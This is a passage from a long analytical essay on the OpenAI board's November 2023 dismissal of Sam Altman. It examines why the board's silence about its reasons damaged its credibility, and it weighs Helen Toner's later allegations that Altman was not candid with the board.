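All of this comes from anonymous sources, several of them apparently sympathetic to the directors. OpenAI's spokesperson said their account of Altman's conversations about Toner "significantly differs from Sam's recollection". An offer to apologize is somewhat inconsistent with that denial, although people sometimes apologize to end a quarrel without accepting the other side's version.

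If the reports are right, the negotiations gave the directors a practical reason to withhold details between Saturday and Tuesday. Altman complained to Murati that they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". They could hardly publish a list of his lies while considering his return. But the talks cannot explain Friday's statement, because Altman had no chance to bargain over it.

### What companies usually say

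OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, so the disclosure rules for listed companies did not apply to it. Even those rules require little when a chief executive leaves. A company listed on an American exchange must report the departure and its date within four business days, on a public document called Form 8-K. It does not have to give a reason, though anything it adds must not mislead investors. But if a director is removed for cause, or resigns over a disagreement about how the company is run, the company must briefly describe the dispute.

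David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in 2026 that nonprofit boards may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, and that failing to give the board complete and reliable information is unacceptable. Elon Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he based his opinion on facts they had asked him to assume. But if he is right, the reason in the statement was sufficient for firing Altman, whether or not the board published its proof.

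Most boards use this freedom. They often agree the wording with the departing executive beforehand, sometimes as part of a severance deal in which both sides promise not to criticize each other. This protects the executive's reputation, helps the company avoid a fight, and spares the directors from admitting that they chose badly. OpenAI's directors had given up this option by keeping their plans from Altman, and they negotiated with him only after publishing their statement.

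Because companies announce departures so politely, outsiders often can't tell whether an executive was fired. In *Retired or Fired*, a summary of work with Ian Gow and David Larcker, Tayan (2017) noted that earlier studies had put the share of forced departures anywhere from 3% to 40%, depending on how the researchers counted. The three examined the Push-out Score, a scale from 0 to 10 devised by the financial journalist Daniel Schauber. A departure gets one point for each of nine warning signs, such as short notice, odd language, an unusually young executive or an unclear reason, and an automatic 10 if the company openly says it fired the executive.

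Larcker, Tayan and Edward Watts later applied the score to 1,399 CEO departures from 2017 to 2021. *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reported that "retired" was the most common official explanation, followed by "resigned" and "stepped down". Departures described in any of these words, or as "departed", had a wide range of scores. Only words like "terminated" and "removed" reliably meant that the board had forced the executive out. According to Board Agenda (2022), 29% of the departures scored 8 or more and 23% scored 2 or less, which left 48% in between.

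Forced departures have become more common since then, or at least easier to spot. *Press citations*, a page from Exechange, the firm Schauber runs, puts the share scoring 8 or more at 42.5% in the year to March 2025. Firing a chief executive was therefore not unusual, but accusing him of a lack of candor in the announcement was.

OpenAI's directors wrote that Altman "will depart", which is ambiguous, but they also said they had lost confidence in him, which made it clear that they had pushed him out. On a score of how likely it is that a board pushed someone out, their statement would presumably earn a 10, or close to it. The score doesn't reflect the reason, so a firing for fraud and a firing over a personality clash can both earn a 10.

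Tayan's example of a middling case is the restaurant chain El Pollo Loco, whose chief executive resigned in March 2017 "solely due to personal reasons". The announcement, which scored 5, was five sentences long and did not praise or thank him. Readers could not tell whether he had been forced out, let alone why. Readers of OpenAI's statement could be certain that Altman had been forced out, and they knew what kind of fault the board alleged, but they were no better able to check the reason.

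## Why did saying so little damage the board's credibility?

The directors' silence most damaged their credibility with the people who had to act on their decision. OpenAI's employees had to decide within days whether to keep working for the board, and Microsoft had to decide how much it could still rely on the company. They asked for examples, politely at first and then with threats. The directors told some of them their reasons orally, but there is no sign that they gave any of them the evidence in writing.

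### Who asked, and what they got

Altman was the first to ask the board for an explanation. In May 2026, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he described his call with the directors on the Friday. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* (Lopatto and Field, 2026), he said they would tell him only that he had not been consistently candid and that they weren't going to get into why. He also said he had warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they replied it was too late to stop it. Altman is hardly a neutral witness, but other people who dealt with the board that weekend describe much the same treatment.

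Employees got to question Sutskever later that day at a meeting of the whole company. They asked whether the firing was a coup and whether backroom removals were a good way to run such an important company. Sutskever conceded that there was "a not ideal element" to the process, but he gave no example of what Altman had done.

According to a summary of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* on Pedro Doria's wiki, Sutskever, Murati and other leaders refused to give substantive answers at the meeting. Employees were left to guess, for example that Altman was running for office or had a conflict of interest. Sutskever's remark that the board was protecting the mission seems to have added to the confusion. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* noted that the remark led some employees to connect the firing with worries about the pace of AI development. They had now heard two official reasons, and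 it wasn't obvious how they fit together.

The executives had better access to the directors. In Keach Hagey's account, as summarized in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and others told the board at one meeting that the executive team would quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes. The directors did not resign, and on Monday the executives were still complaining that they had no written evidence.

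The executives had heard some explanation, though. Employees wrote in their letter to the board that the leadership team had "carefully listened to your concerns", and Murati told Altman by text that the directors had taken her through their reasons. But the executives seem to have lacked details they could check for themselves or show to anyone else.

At first, Microsoft supported the board's choice in public. In a statement emailed to reporters on Friday and quoted by O'Brien, it said it "remains committed to Mira and their team". Meanwhile its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted to know what had happened. He later told the jury in Musk's case that the phrase about candor "just didn't sort of suffice", given how much Microsoft had invested, and that the directors could have described the incidents to him. Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial* quotes CNBC's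 report of this testimony.

Nadella never got "a specific answer" about the firing, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI was 'amateur city'*. But he agreed that a lack of candor would be grounds for firing a chief executive, so the directors only had to show their biggest investor that Altman had not been candid. Without examples, Nadella guessed that the reason was jealousy or miscommunication.

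Reid Hoffman, then a Microsoft director, called around to find out whether Altman had committed a clear offence. He later said he had been looking for embezzlement or sexual harassment and "just found nothing".

Nadella's testimony deserves somewhat less weight because Musk was also suing Microsoft, and Microsoft's intervention looks more like a rescue if the board was incompetent. But the directors' own allies saw the same failure.

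OpenAI's other investors had no vote, so they turned to threats. By Monday several venture capitalists were looking for legal means to force the board to reverse its decision. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman's ousting* (2023), a reprint from the Financial Times, quotes someone at one fund who said that legal action "could come as soon as tomorrow" but did not specify what kind. It is hard to see what investors could have claimed, since they had signed papers accepting that the mission came before their returns.

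Even Emmett Shear, the directors' own choice as chief executive, criticized how they had acted. In his first public note, he said he had checked their reasoning, but he also wrote that "the process and communications" had been "handled very badly" and had "seriously damaged our trust", as Good Morning America reported. He promised to hire an independent investigator to look into the whole process, according to Fox Business' *What to know about OpenAI's new interim CEO Emmett Shear*. Shear may have wanted the investigation more for the staff's benefit than his own. But he too reportedly had trouble getting detailed reasons in writing, and a board can hardly use the usual excuses for secrecy with a chief executive it has just hired.

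### The employee letter

Murati's name came first on the letter. By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed it, according to people with direct knowledge cited by The Irish Times. Another count is 745, and Field puts the number at more than 750. The total rose quickly during the day, from nearly 500 in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, which printed the full text, to more than 730 in a later version of WIRED's report, *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*.

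The signatories wanted every director to resign after appointing two new independent ones, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and they wanted Altman and Brockman back. If the directors refused, employees "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary. The signatories also complained that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" despite many requests for specific facts.

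Nearly everything in the letter concerns the directors' conduct: their process, their competence, and their decision to replace Murati after two days. The signatories did not claim that Altman had been candid, since most employees had never attended a board meeting and couldn't have known what he told the directors. The 97% signing rate is therefore overwhelming evidence that staff had lost confidence in the board, or at least preferred Altman to it, but very little evidence about whether the charge was true.

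The directors did themselves particular harm by telling the executives, according to the letter, that even the destruction of OpenAI "would be consistent with the mission". The remark is defensible in principle, because a nonprofit whose Charter puts humanity first ought to be willing to close its company if it thinks the company is dangerous. But the directors had not shown that anything so serious was at stake, and the remark must have sounded reckless to employees who had just lost a popular boss for reasons nobody would explain.

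In December, after she had left the board, Toner gave a much milder account of their aims. She told the Wall Street Journal that the goal had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission" (Fortune, 2023).

In private, some of Altman's supporters doubted that the letter would work. When Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send it, she replied that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits", according to the texts in Field. The Irish Times similarly reported, citing someone with direct knowledge of the negotiations, that the board was prepared to test whether employees would really leave. The board gave up about a day later.

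### Sutskever's reversal

Sutskever was still a director when he signed the letter. In a public post that Monday, he wrote that he deeply regretted his "participation in the board's actions" and had "never intended to harm OpenAI", as Fortune (2023) reported. He promised to do everything he could to reunite the company.

Sutskever's support for the petition badly weakened the three directors who held out. They could still outvote him, because the board had shrunk to four when they removed Altman and Brockman. But Sutskever had worked with Altman for years, and most people thought he had led the effort to remove him. If he regretted it, outsiders could reasonably suspect that the evidence had been thin. Early on Monday, Murati texted Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, that they were "close to having the board resign", and gave Sutskever's support for the petition as the reason.

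However, Sutskever did not say that the evidence was thin. He retracted nothing in his post and did not mention candor. He had also signed a complaint that the board had never provided written evidence, although he had compiled a long memo for the other directors. The complaint was accurate as far as the staff were concerned, since nobody had shown them the memo, but Sutskever can hardly have believed that no evidence existed.

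In his deposition, Sutskever explained his change of mind by saying he had felt that if Altman did not return, "then OpenAI would be destroyed". Staff also pressured him throughout the weekend, and Brockman's wife, Anna, pleaded with him at the office to reconsider. According to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he still said at the trial that he had spent months gathering evidence of what he called a pattern of deception, and that his concerns went back about a year before the firing. He seems to have still doubted Altman's honesty but decided that firing him was not worth the damage, though outsiders in November 2023 saw only Sutskever's regret.

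### What silence implies

Many people reasoned that if the board had good evidence, it would have published it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made formal versions of this argument in separate 1981 papers. They considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can choose whether to prove it, and showed that under certain conditions buyers should assume the worst if the seller stays quiet.

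Suppose, for example, that inspectors give each restaurant a hygiene score from 1 to 10, which it may display or hide, and that all the scores are equally common. If every restaurant hid its score, diners would assume the average, 5.5, so restaurants with a 6 or more would gain by displaying theirs. Diners would then assume that a hidden score was 3, the average of the remaining scores, so the 4s and 5s would gain by displaying theirs too. The 3s would follow, then the 2s, until only restaurants with the lowest score still hid it.

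The result depends on three strong assumptions: displaying the certificate costs nothing, diners can trust it, and they know that every restaurant has one. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that if disclosure is costly, some sellers with fairly good news will also keep quiet, so buyers should judge silence less harshly. Disclosure had drawbacks for OpenAI's directors too, including the risk of a lawsuit and of exposing the people who had talked to them.

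An example with invented numbers shows how silence can affect an outsider's view of a board's evidence. Suppose 100 boards have each accused a chief executive of lacking candor, and half have strong evidence while half have weak evidence. An outsider who knows only this should put the chance that a given board has strong evidence at 50%. Suppose also that boards with strong evidence publish it 80% of the time, and boards with weak evidence publish it 10% of the time. Then 10 boards with strong evidence and 45 with weak evidence stay silent, so the outsider should put the chance that a silent board has strong evidence at 10 in 55, or about 18%.

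Now suppose that legal risk and the need to protect sources stop most of the strong boards from publishing, so that only 20% do. Then 40 strong boards stay silent, along with the same 45 weak ones, and the chance that a silent board has strong evidence is 40 in 85, or about 47%. The outsider therefore learns almost nothing from a board's silence.

| Illustrative assumption | Silent boards with strong evidence | Silent boards with weak evidence | Chance that a silent board's evidence is strong |
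|---|---|---|---|
| Few obstacles to publishing | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| Serious obstacles to publishing | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| Outsider thinks either equally likely | 25 | 45 | 36% |

The starting point also matters. Someone who took Friday's harsh wording as a sign of strong evidence might have begun at 80%. Silence would lower that figure to 47% if there were few obstacles to publishing, but only to 78% if the obstacles were serious.

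In November 2023 outsiders knew only part of this. Anyone could see that Altman had rich friends and good lawyers, and could guess that a careful board would worry about being sued. The need to protect sources was much harder to see. Murati was one of the board's main sources, but her name was at the top of the letter demanding Altman's return, so she seemed very unlikely to have complained about him. An outsider who didn't know which row of the table applied might have landed near the third, thinking the board's evidence was more likely weak than strong without being sure.

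The board's silence looked worse as the days passed, partly because the directors had more and more to gain from speaking. On Friday they might have expected to get by without explaining themselves, but by Monday they were about to lose the company. A board with strong evidence and few obstacles to sharing it would surely have shared it by then, so either the evidence was weak or the obstacles were severe.

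The directors also turned down private requests. They could have shown Nadella a document without publishing it, or let Shear read the memo in a room with a lawyer, with little risk of a defamation suit. Nadella might have told Altman who had talked, since the two were in close touch, but the directors could have chosen examples from their own experience. People who asked in private therefore had better grounds than the public for doubting the board, and the first row of the table was a fairer guide for them.

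Those doubts were reasonable given what people knew, but partly mistaken, because the directors did have a thick file of documents. Nobody outside the boardroom could judge at the time how strong those documents were as evidence.

### Other reasons to want Altman back

Employees and investors had plenty of reasons to want Altman back whatever he had told the directors, so the board's silence alone doesn't explain the reversal.

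Many employees simply supported Altman. Hundreds posted hearts online in a coordinated campaign, many with the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people". An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg News in December that the senior leadership had unanimously asked for his return, though by then Altman was in charge again and the company had good reason to stress this. The directors had badly misjudged his popularity. One person told Bloomberg that they had not expected so many employees to rally to him so quickly.

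Employees also had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The group planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and conceivably more, according to Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. If employees had sold all of that stock, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. Most would probably have received less, because other shareholders could sell too and the shares were surely not spread evenly.

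Thrive reportedly put the share sale on hold within hours of the firing and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman came back. The sale resumed after he returned. An employee who had never thought about Altman's candor could therefore have signed because a million dollars or more was at stake. That makes the signatures less informative about his candor, even if they were sincere.

Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable. Its lawyers had drawn up papers for a new company by Saturday 18 November, according to California Insider's account of documents shown in court. On Sunday Microsoft said it would hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reported that Nadella later said he wanted "to hang on to the band" and feared they might otherwise start their own company or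 join a rival.

The promise of jobs for everyone was less firm than the employee letter made it sound. Business Insider's sources said it was only verbal, according to a report that the blog plawiuk (2023) reposted. But employees had other options. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, and an investor told the Financial Times that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff.

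Signing also carried little risk, since the letter said only that employees "may" resign and so committed nobody to leaving. Not signing would have been awkward when nearly everyone else had, and some people who hesitated got calls and messages from colleagues imploring them to sign. Employees hoping to cash in their shares had good reason to threaten to leave but little reason to follow through, since moving to Microsoft might have meant giving up the payout. Many of the 747 may have been bluffing. The three remaining directors apparently considered testing the threat, but if employees had carried it out, almost no company would have been left to oversee.

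Meanwhile, Altman's supporters were giving their own account. He set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco, with help from Brian Chesky of Airbnb and the crisis-communications specialist Chris Lehane. Lehane has insisted that the firing was a coup by effective altruists, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible and often worry about AI. Chesky kept in touch with Kara Swisher and passed on criticism of the board.

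Zvi argues that the story of a coup by people worried about AI safety was false, and that Altman's allies were largely responsible for spreading it. He has strong views on the subject, since he thinks Altman deserved to go, but the directors did make the story easy to spread. They gave journalists nothing beyond their published statement, while Altman's side supplied quotes and a narrative.

These causes are hard to separate, but the timing helps a little. Employees already knew over the weekend how little the board had explained, yet most of the signatures came on Monday. In between, talks about Altman's return had failed, the directors had replaced Murati with a stranger, and Microsoft had offered jobs. WIRED reported that employees stayed up all night after hearing that Altman would not be coming back, and that many were frustrated by the lack of communication about his firing.

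Loyalty, money and the offer of jobs can probably explain why a majority of employees wanted Altman back, but they don't explain as well why 97% did. In a company of 770 people, some must have disliked Altman, worried about safety, or had few shares to sell. Those people would have been the most likely to side with the board, but it had given them nothing they could use to defend its decision to their colleagues.

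### Would two or three examples have been enough?

Suppose the directors had added a paragraph to Friday's statement saying that they learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman misrepresented one director's opinion to another while trying to get a colleague off the board. Suppose they had also included an incident from Sutskever's memos that did not reveal who reported it, and said that they had documents for all three and would show them to an independent investigator.

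The best argument that giving examples would have worked is that several important people were open to persuasion on Friday. Nadella accepted that a lack of candor can justify a dismissal, and Microsoft had publicly committed to working with Murati. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, as Field reported. Murati later testified that the board "wasn't transparent" about the firing, as Robertson and colleagues reported. With a paragraph of examples, she could have defended the decision to her staff without admitting that she had contributed to it.

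The directors also didn't need to persuade everyone. If 300 employees had declined to sign, OpenAI could have kept going with them, at least for a while, and the threat to leave would have been much weaker. Sutskever would have had less reason to fear that the company was about to collapse. If Microsoft had hesitated over the weekend, employees might have had no job offer to back up their threat on Monday.

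However, Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter, and they knew more about the case against Altman than anyone except the three remaining directors. Sutskever had compiled much of the evidence, and Murati had supplied some of it and then heard the directors' full explanation. If all the evidence did not keep them on the board's side, it is hard to believe that a paragraph of explanation would have kept several hundred employees there who had never seen that evidence and were waiting to sell their shares.

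Altman would also have replied. He could have called ChatGPT a modest research preview, as he later did, and described the quarrel over Toner as a misunderstanding. Many readers would have found the examples petty next to the company's success. On Tuesday 21 November, The New York Times reported on his attempt to push Toner out, and the report did not stop his return that night. This is weak evidence, because the report relied on unnamed sources and came after nearly everyone had signed and the talks were well advanced. But former directors have since described their complaints in detail, some under oath, and he has kept his job.

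Even if the board had said more, Altman would probably have returned, though his return would have been less certain and might have taken a longer fight. Too many employees stood to lose money without him, and Microsoft could offer them jobs. A fuller statement would have had more effect on the terms of his return. Specific public charges would have made it harder for his supporters to dismiss the firing as a baseless coup, and the outgoing directors could have demanded an investigation that answered each charge in public.

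## What did Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley later say Altman had concealed?

For six months after Altman's return, nearly everything the public learned about his alleged lapses came from anonymous sources. Toner spoke to The Wall Street Journal in December 2023, and Kanebridge News reprinted the interview as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. She said the directors had fired Altman because they did not trust him, but she wouldn't give specifics or discuss her own dealings with him. Unnamed people told the Journal that he had gone behind her back to get her off the board. The Washington Post also reported that month that senior staff had complained to the directors about how he treated people.

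Toner and McCauley made the charge under their own names in an essay for The Economist on 26 May 2024. They wrote that Altman's "long-standing patterns of behaviour" had undermined the board's oversight of "key decisions and internal safety protocols". They stood by the dismissal because of the board's duty to provide independent oversight, according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). But in the essay they mainly argued that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves, and they described no incident in enough detail for a reader to check.

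Two days later, on The TED AI Show, Toner accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She gave four examples from the board's own experience, added complaints from two executives, and said there were more that she couldn't share. Fortune (2024) observed that until then, the lack of clear reasons had made Altman look like a man wronged by "clumsy amateurs". Toner alone made the detailed charges. McCauley had signed only the general ones, but she backed some of Toner's under oath two years later.

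### The launch of ChatGPT

The disagreement about ChatGPT's launch is over whether Altman should have told the directors. Nobody seriously disputes that they learned about it from Twitter, since Altman has conceded that he probably didn't email them about it.

In an interview soon after Toner's, Altman said ChatGPT was a low-key release built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for about eight months. He also said he had discussed release plans with the board.

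OpenAI seems to have expected very little from the launch of ChatGPT. The Atlantic reported that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it. Some who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Peter Hartree quoted this report in *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* (2024), which reviews Toner's claims one by one. He accepted that her account of the launch was true but thought it showed misconduct only if Altman had broken a clear expectation set by the board. No former director has identified such an expectation.

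That is a strict test, because candor includes telling the board things it has not asked about. Altman's defense also counts partly against him, because if he had been discussing release plans with the directors for months, he knew they were interested in releases and could have told them in a short email. The directors were supposed to judge whether OpenAI was releasing AI responsibly, which is hard to do after a release.

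Still, Altman was probably not legally obliged to tell the board in advance about a launch that much of the staff overlooked. Taken alone, the episode suggests that he was careless about the board, or perhaps had a low opinion of it.

### A venture fund in Altman's name

OpenAI launched its Startup Fund in late 2021 to invest in young AI companies, including the video editor Descript and the legal tool Harvey. By May 2023 it had $175 million in commitments, some from Microsoft and other outside investors. Axios (2024) reported in February that the fund's legal owner was Altman, not OpenAI or its nonprofit.

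Toner said that Altman never told the directors this, even though he was "constantly" claiming to be an independent board member with no financial interest in the company. A chief executive would not normally count as an independent director, but at OpenAI independence had more to do with having no financial stake, because directors with a stake could not take part in some votes. If Altman had an interest that his colleagues didn't know about, they could not tell when he should stay out of a vote.

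The firm that controls a venture fund typically charges about 2% of the fund's money each year and keeps 20% of the profit. On $175 million, that would be $3.5 million a year, plus $35 million if the investments doubled in value. OpenAI denied that Altman had any such arrangement. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had wanted to start quickly and that, because of its structure, the easiest way was "to put it in Sam's name". In April 2024 a regulatory filing showed that Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since 2021, had taken over from Altman. OpenAI called the original setup temporary and said it had involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam", according to Quartz.

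More than two years is a long time for an arrangement described as "temporary", but the rest of the explanation may well be true. Hartree pointed out that the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating OpenAI in February 2024, so a lie about the fund would have been risky. But even an owner who takes no profit has some power. For example, he could favor the startups he has backed over their competitors. When the directors fired Altman, he was still the legal owner of a fund with OpenAI's name on it.

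Altman's ownership of the fund is therefore established, but the claim that he didn't tell the board rests mainly on Toner's word. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes Hagey's reporting, offers some support by describing the directors as surprised to learn who owned the fund. OpenAI addressed why Altman held it and whether he profited, but not whether he had told the board.

The claim that Altman constantly said he had no financial interest is weaker. Hartree searched for a public example and found none. The closest was a Senate hearing in May 2023, where Altman said, "I have no equity in OpenAI", which was accurate but incomplete. But Toner may have been describing what Altman said in board meetings, which Hartree could not search.

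The argument that Altman had a duty to tell the board is stronger for the fund than for ChatGPT. In *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue a chief executive who had allegedly failed to tell his board about a pay proposal while he was negotiating a merger. The test was whether directors would have considered the information important to their decision. Altman could answer that the fund was not important because he earned nothing from it, but that was for the other directors to judge, and they couldn't do so without knowing about the fund.

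### Information about safety processes

Toner said that "on multiple occasions" Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes were working or what needed to change. This may be the most serious of her examples, though it is also the vaguest.

She named no process and gave no date. At the end of 2024 the public had only her word for it, along with the line about safety protocols that McCauley had co-signed. Hartree thought the charge could be "a big deal" but had nothing with which to assess it. (Journalists later connected it with a dispute over which features of GPT-4 a safety panel had approved.)

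An executive might not mention a launch because he thought it too minor, but that wouldn't excuse telling the board that a safety check had taken place when it hadn't. His staff might have misinformed him, or he might have misunderstood a new procedure at a fast-growing company. An honest mistake would not be a breach of duty, though repeated mistakes about the same subject would still be a good reason to stop relying on him. Altman was responsible for this even without a special rule, because a chief executive who reports to the board on safety has to take reasonable care to get it right.

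### The research paper

In October 2023 Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Toner worked, published a paper she had co-written about how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. Toner and her co-authors recommended "costly signals", which the center defines as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to follow through. Outsiders learn little from a company's promise to be careful, because a careless company can make the same promise.

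Most of the paper was about governments, but one of its three case studies covered companies that build large language models and compared what OpenAI and Anthropic had done to demonstrate caution. Alongside GPT-4, OpenAI had published a "system card", a document describing the model's risks. Anthropic had finished its chatbot, Claude, but held it back until another company released something similar. The paper described this as a credible signal because Anthropic gave up possible revenue by waiting. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, it also said Anthropic had avoided the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have provoked.

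Altman had some reason to be annoyed. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and Toner, one of OpenAI's directors, had just published a paper that compared the company unfavorably with a competitor. In an email seen by The New York Times and quoted by Futurism, he wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner could reply that she had written as a scholar, and that a director of this nonprofit owed loyalty to its mission, not to ChatGPT's reputation. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and Altman was entitled to ask the other directors openly to remove her.

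Toner's complaint was about how he went about it. She said the substance of the paper had nothing to do with his firing, and that the problem was that he "started lying to other board members" to push her out. Journalists had already published several versions of the story:

- The Wall Street Journal's sources said that in one conversation, Altman left a director with a "misleading perception" that another director thought Toner should leave.
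- The New Yorker's source said he misrepresented several directors as supporting her removal, and that he had done similar things for years.
- The New York Times' sources were the most specific. They said he told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner gone, which McCauley called "absolutely false" when they asked her.

If Altman explicitly told a colleague that McCauley wanted Toner out, and she had said nothing of the kind, it is hard to see how he could have believed it. But he could have given a misleading impression innocently. McCauley might have grumbled about the paper, for instance, and Altman might have read more into it than she meant.

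Toner also wasn't part of these conversations, so she was not the best witness to them. McCauley knew her own opinion, but only the directors Altman spoke to could say how he had described it. Those were presumably Sutskever and D'Angelo, and neither had given a public account by the end of 2024. Hartree noted that the anonymous sources might have been Toner and McCauley, in which case the three newspaper and magazine reports would add little to Toner's own statement.

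Reports of Altman's offer to apologize are also inconsistent. Bloomberg News' sources said he had offered to apologize for misrepresenting directors' views, which would come close to admitting the charge. Kanebridge News reported that he had offered to apologize for his behavior toward Toner over the paper, which might mean only that he had been too harsh with her. He returned to the company without apologizing.

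If the Times' version is right, the lie could have decided who controlled OpenAI. Under the 2016 bylaws, Altman needed four of the six directors to remove Toner. If he could count on Brockman, a director who believed that McCauley had already agreed would have thought there were three votes for removal and that their own would settle it, when there were only two. This could be seen as a breach of a director's duty to colleagues even without a written policy against it. But in 2024 there was no proof that it happened that way.

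### Complaints from two executives

Toner said that, mostly in October 2023, two executives "suddenly started telling us about their own experiences with Sam". They told the directors that they couldn't trust him, that he had created a toxic atmosphere, and that he was not the right person to lead OpenAI to AGI. They used the phrase "psychological abuse" and saw no point in giving him feedback because they didn't think he would change. According to Toner, they also sent screenshots and documents that showed him lying and manipulating people.

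The Washington Post had reported much of this in December 2023. Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior* quotes an extract in which "a small number of senior leaders", some of whom managed large teams, complained that Altman had pitted employees against each other and caused chaos and delays. But the newspaper attributed the story to two people familiar with the board's thinking, so it may not be independent of Toner's account.

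In March 2024 The New York Times identified Murati and Sutskever as having raised concerns. Sutskever's lawyer said it was "categorically false" that he had approached the board. Murati's lawyer said it was "flat wrong" that she had approached the board to get Altman fired or had supported its actions. Murati told staff that she had given feedback to individual directors who asked for it, and that it was "all feedback Sam already knew".

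Murati denied that she had started the conversations or wanted Altman fired, but confirmed that she had criticized him to directors. Her account conflicts with Toner's mainly on whether Murati had said Altman was unfit to lead the company. Hartree thought that either one of them was not being candid or Toner meant someone else, and he called the charge a case of "he said, she said".

The evidence for this looks stronger now. Murati testified in 2026 that Altman was sometimes deceptive with her, and that her concern was about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). She also told The New Yorker that she stood by what she had shared with the board, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.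 Newsday reported that Toner testified the process began when Sutskever reached out to confide his concerns, which is hard to reconcile with what his lawyer had said.

Hartree's more general objection was that such complaints should barely change outsiders' minds. He guessed that a journalist could find five employees at almost any S&P 500 company who would say anonymously that the chief executive was frightening and manipulative. This is a good warning about anonymous complaints from a workforce of thousands, but it applies much less to complaints from the chief technology officer and the chief scientist, who were among the few people working directly with Altman.

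Hartree made an exception for people who gave their names. One was Geoffrey Irving, who had worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years. Irving wrote publicly that Altman had always been nice to him but had lied to him "on various occasions" and had treated others worse.

How a chief executive treats his staff is a separate matter from how candid he is with his board, and Altman had no obvious duty to report complaints about himself. "Psychological abuse" is also a very broad phrase, and nobody had publicly described an incident that would let others judge whether it was fair. The claim that Altman told different people different things was the most relevant to his candor. Directors who heard it from two of his closest colleagues had reason to wonder whether he had told them the same things he told others.

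### Altman and the new board respond

Altman said he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. Hartree took this as a denial that he had lied to the board, though Altman did not say so explicitly.

Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers answered Toner and McCauley in The Economist at the end of May 2024. They wrote that they did "not accept the claims" about events at OpenAI and that WilmerHale had already reviewed the matter thoroughly. They also said that in six months of "nearly daily contact" with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They agreed with Toner and McCauley that AI needs effective regulation, according to The Star.

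Taylor and Summers knew more than any outside commentator, because WilmerHale had briefed them on its findings. They also had reputations to protect, so backing Altman so warmly would have been a strange risk if they had seen clear proof that he lied to directors.

Their reply nevertheless gave few specifics. They discussed only one incident, the launch of ChatGPT, and made the same point as Altman, that the underlying model was already available. They did not say that the directors had known about the Startup Fund, or that Altman had given the board accurate information about safety processes. They quoted the review's finding that the removal did not arise from concerns about safety, finances or statements to investors and customers. That list does not mention misleading the board, which is what Toner accused Altman of doing.

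Altman's six good months with a new board are also weak evidence of how he treated the old one. He had just lost his job over candor, and lawyers were investigating him for about half of that time, so he had strong reasons to be forthcoming. His behavior suggests that he could keep a board informed when he wanted to, which is some evidence against the executives' view that he was incapable of changing.

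Taylor also sent a statement to The TED AI Show, saying he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues" and noting that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. Marcus took Toner's side in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. Some of her critics had portrayed the directors as willing to destroy the company, but Marcus pointed out that when they faced that choice, they gave up their seats and let Altman come back.

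### Can a pattern justify distrust?

Toner based her case on all the incidents together. She said that after them, all four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Critics could answer that five weak accusations are still weak when combined.

Several incidents together can justify a suspicion that one alone would not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that directors start with a 10% suspicion that their chief executive is dishonest with them, and that each incident is twice as likely under a dishonest executive as under an honest but disorganized one. After one incident, their suspicion should rise to 18%, which is too low to justify firing anyone. After five, it should be 78%.

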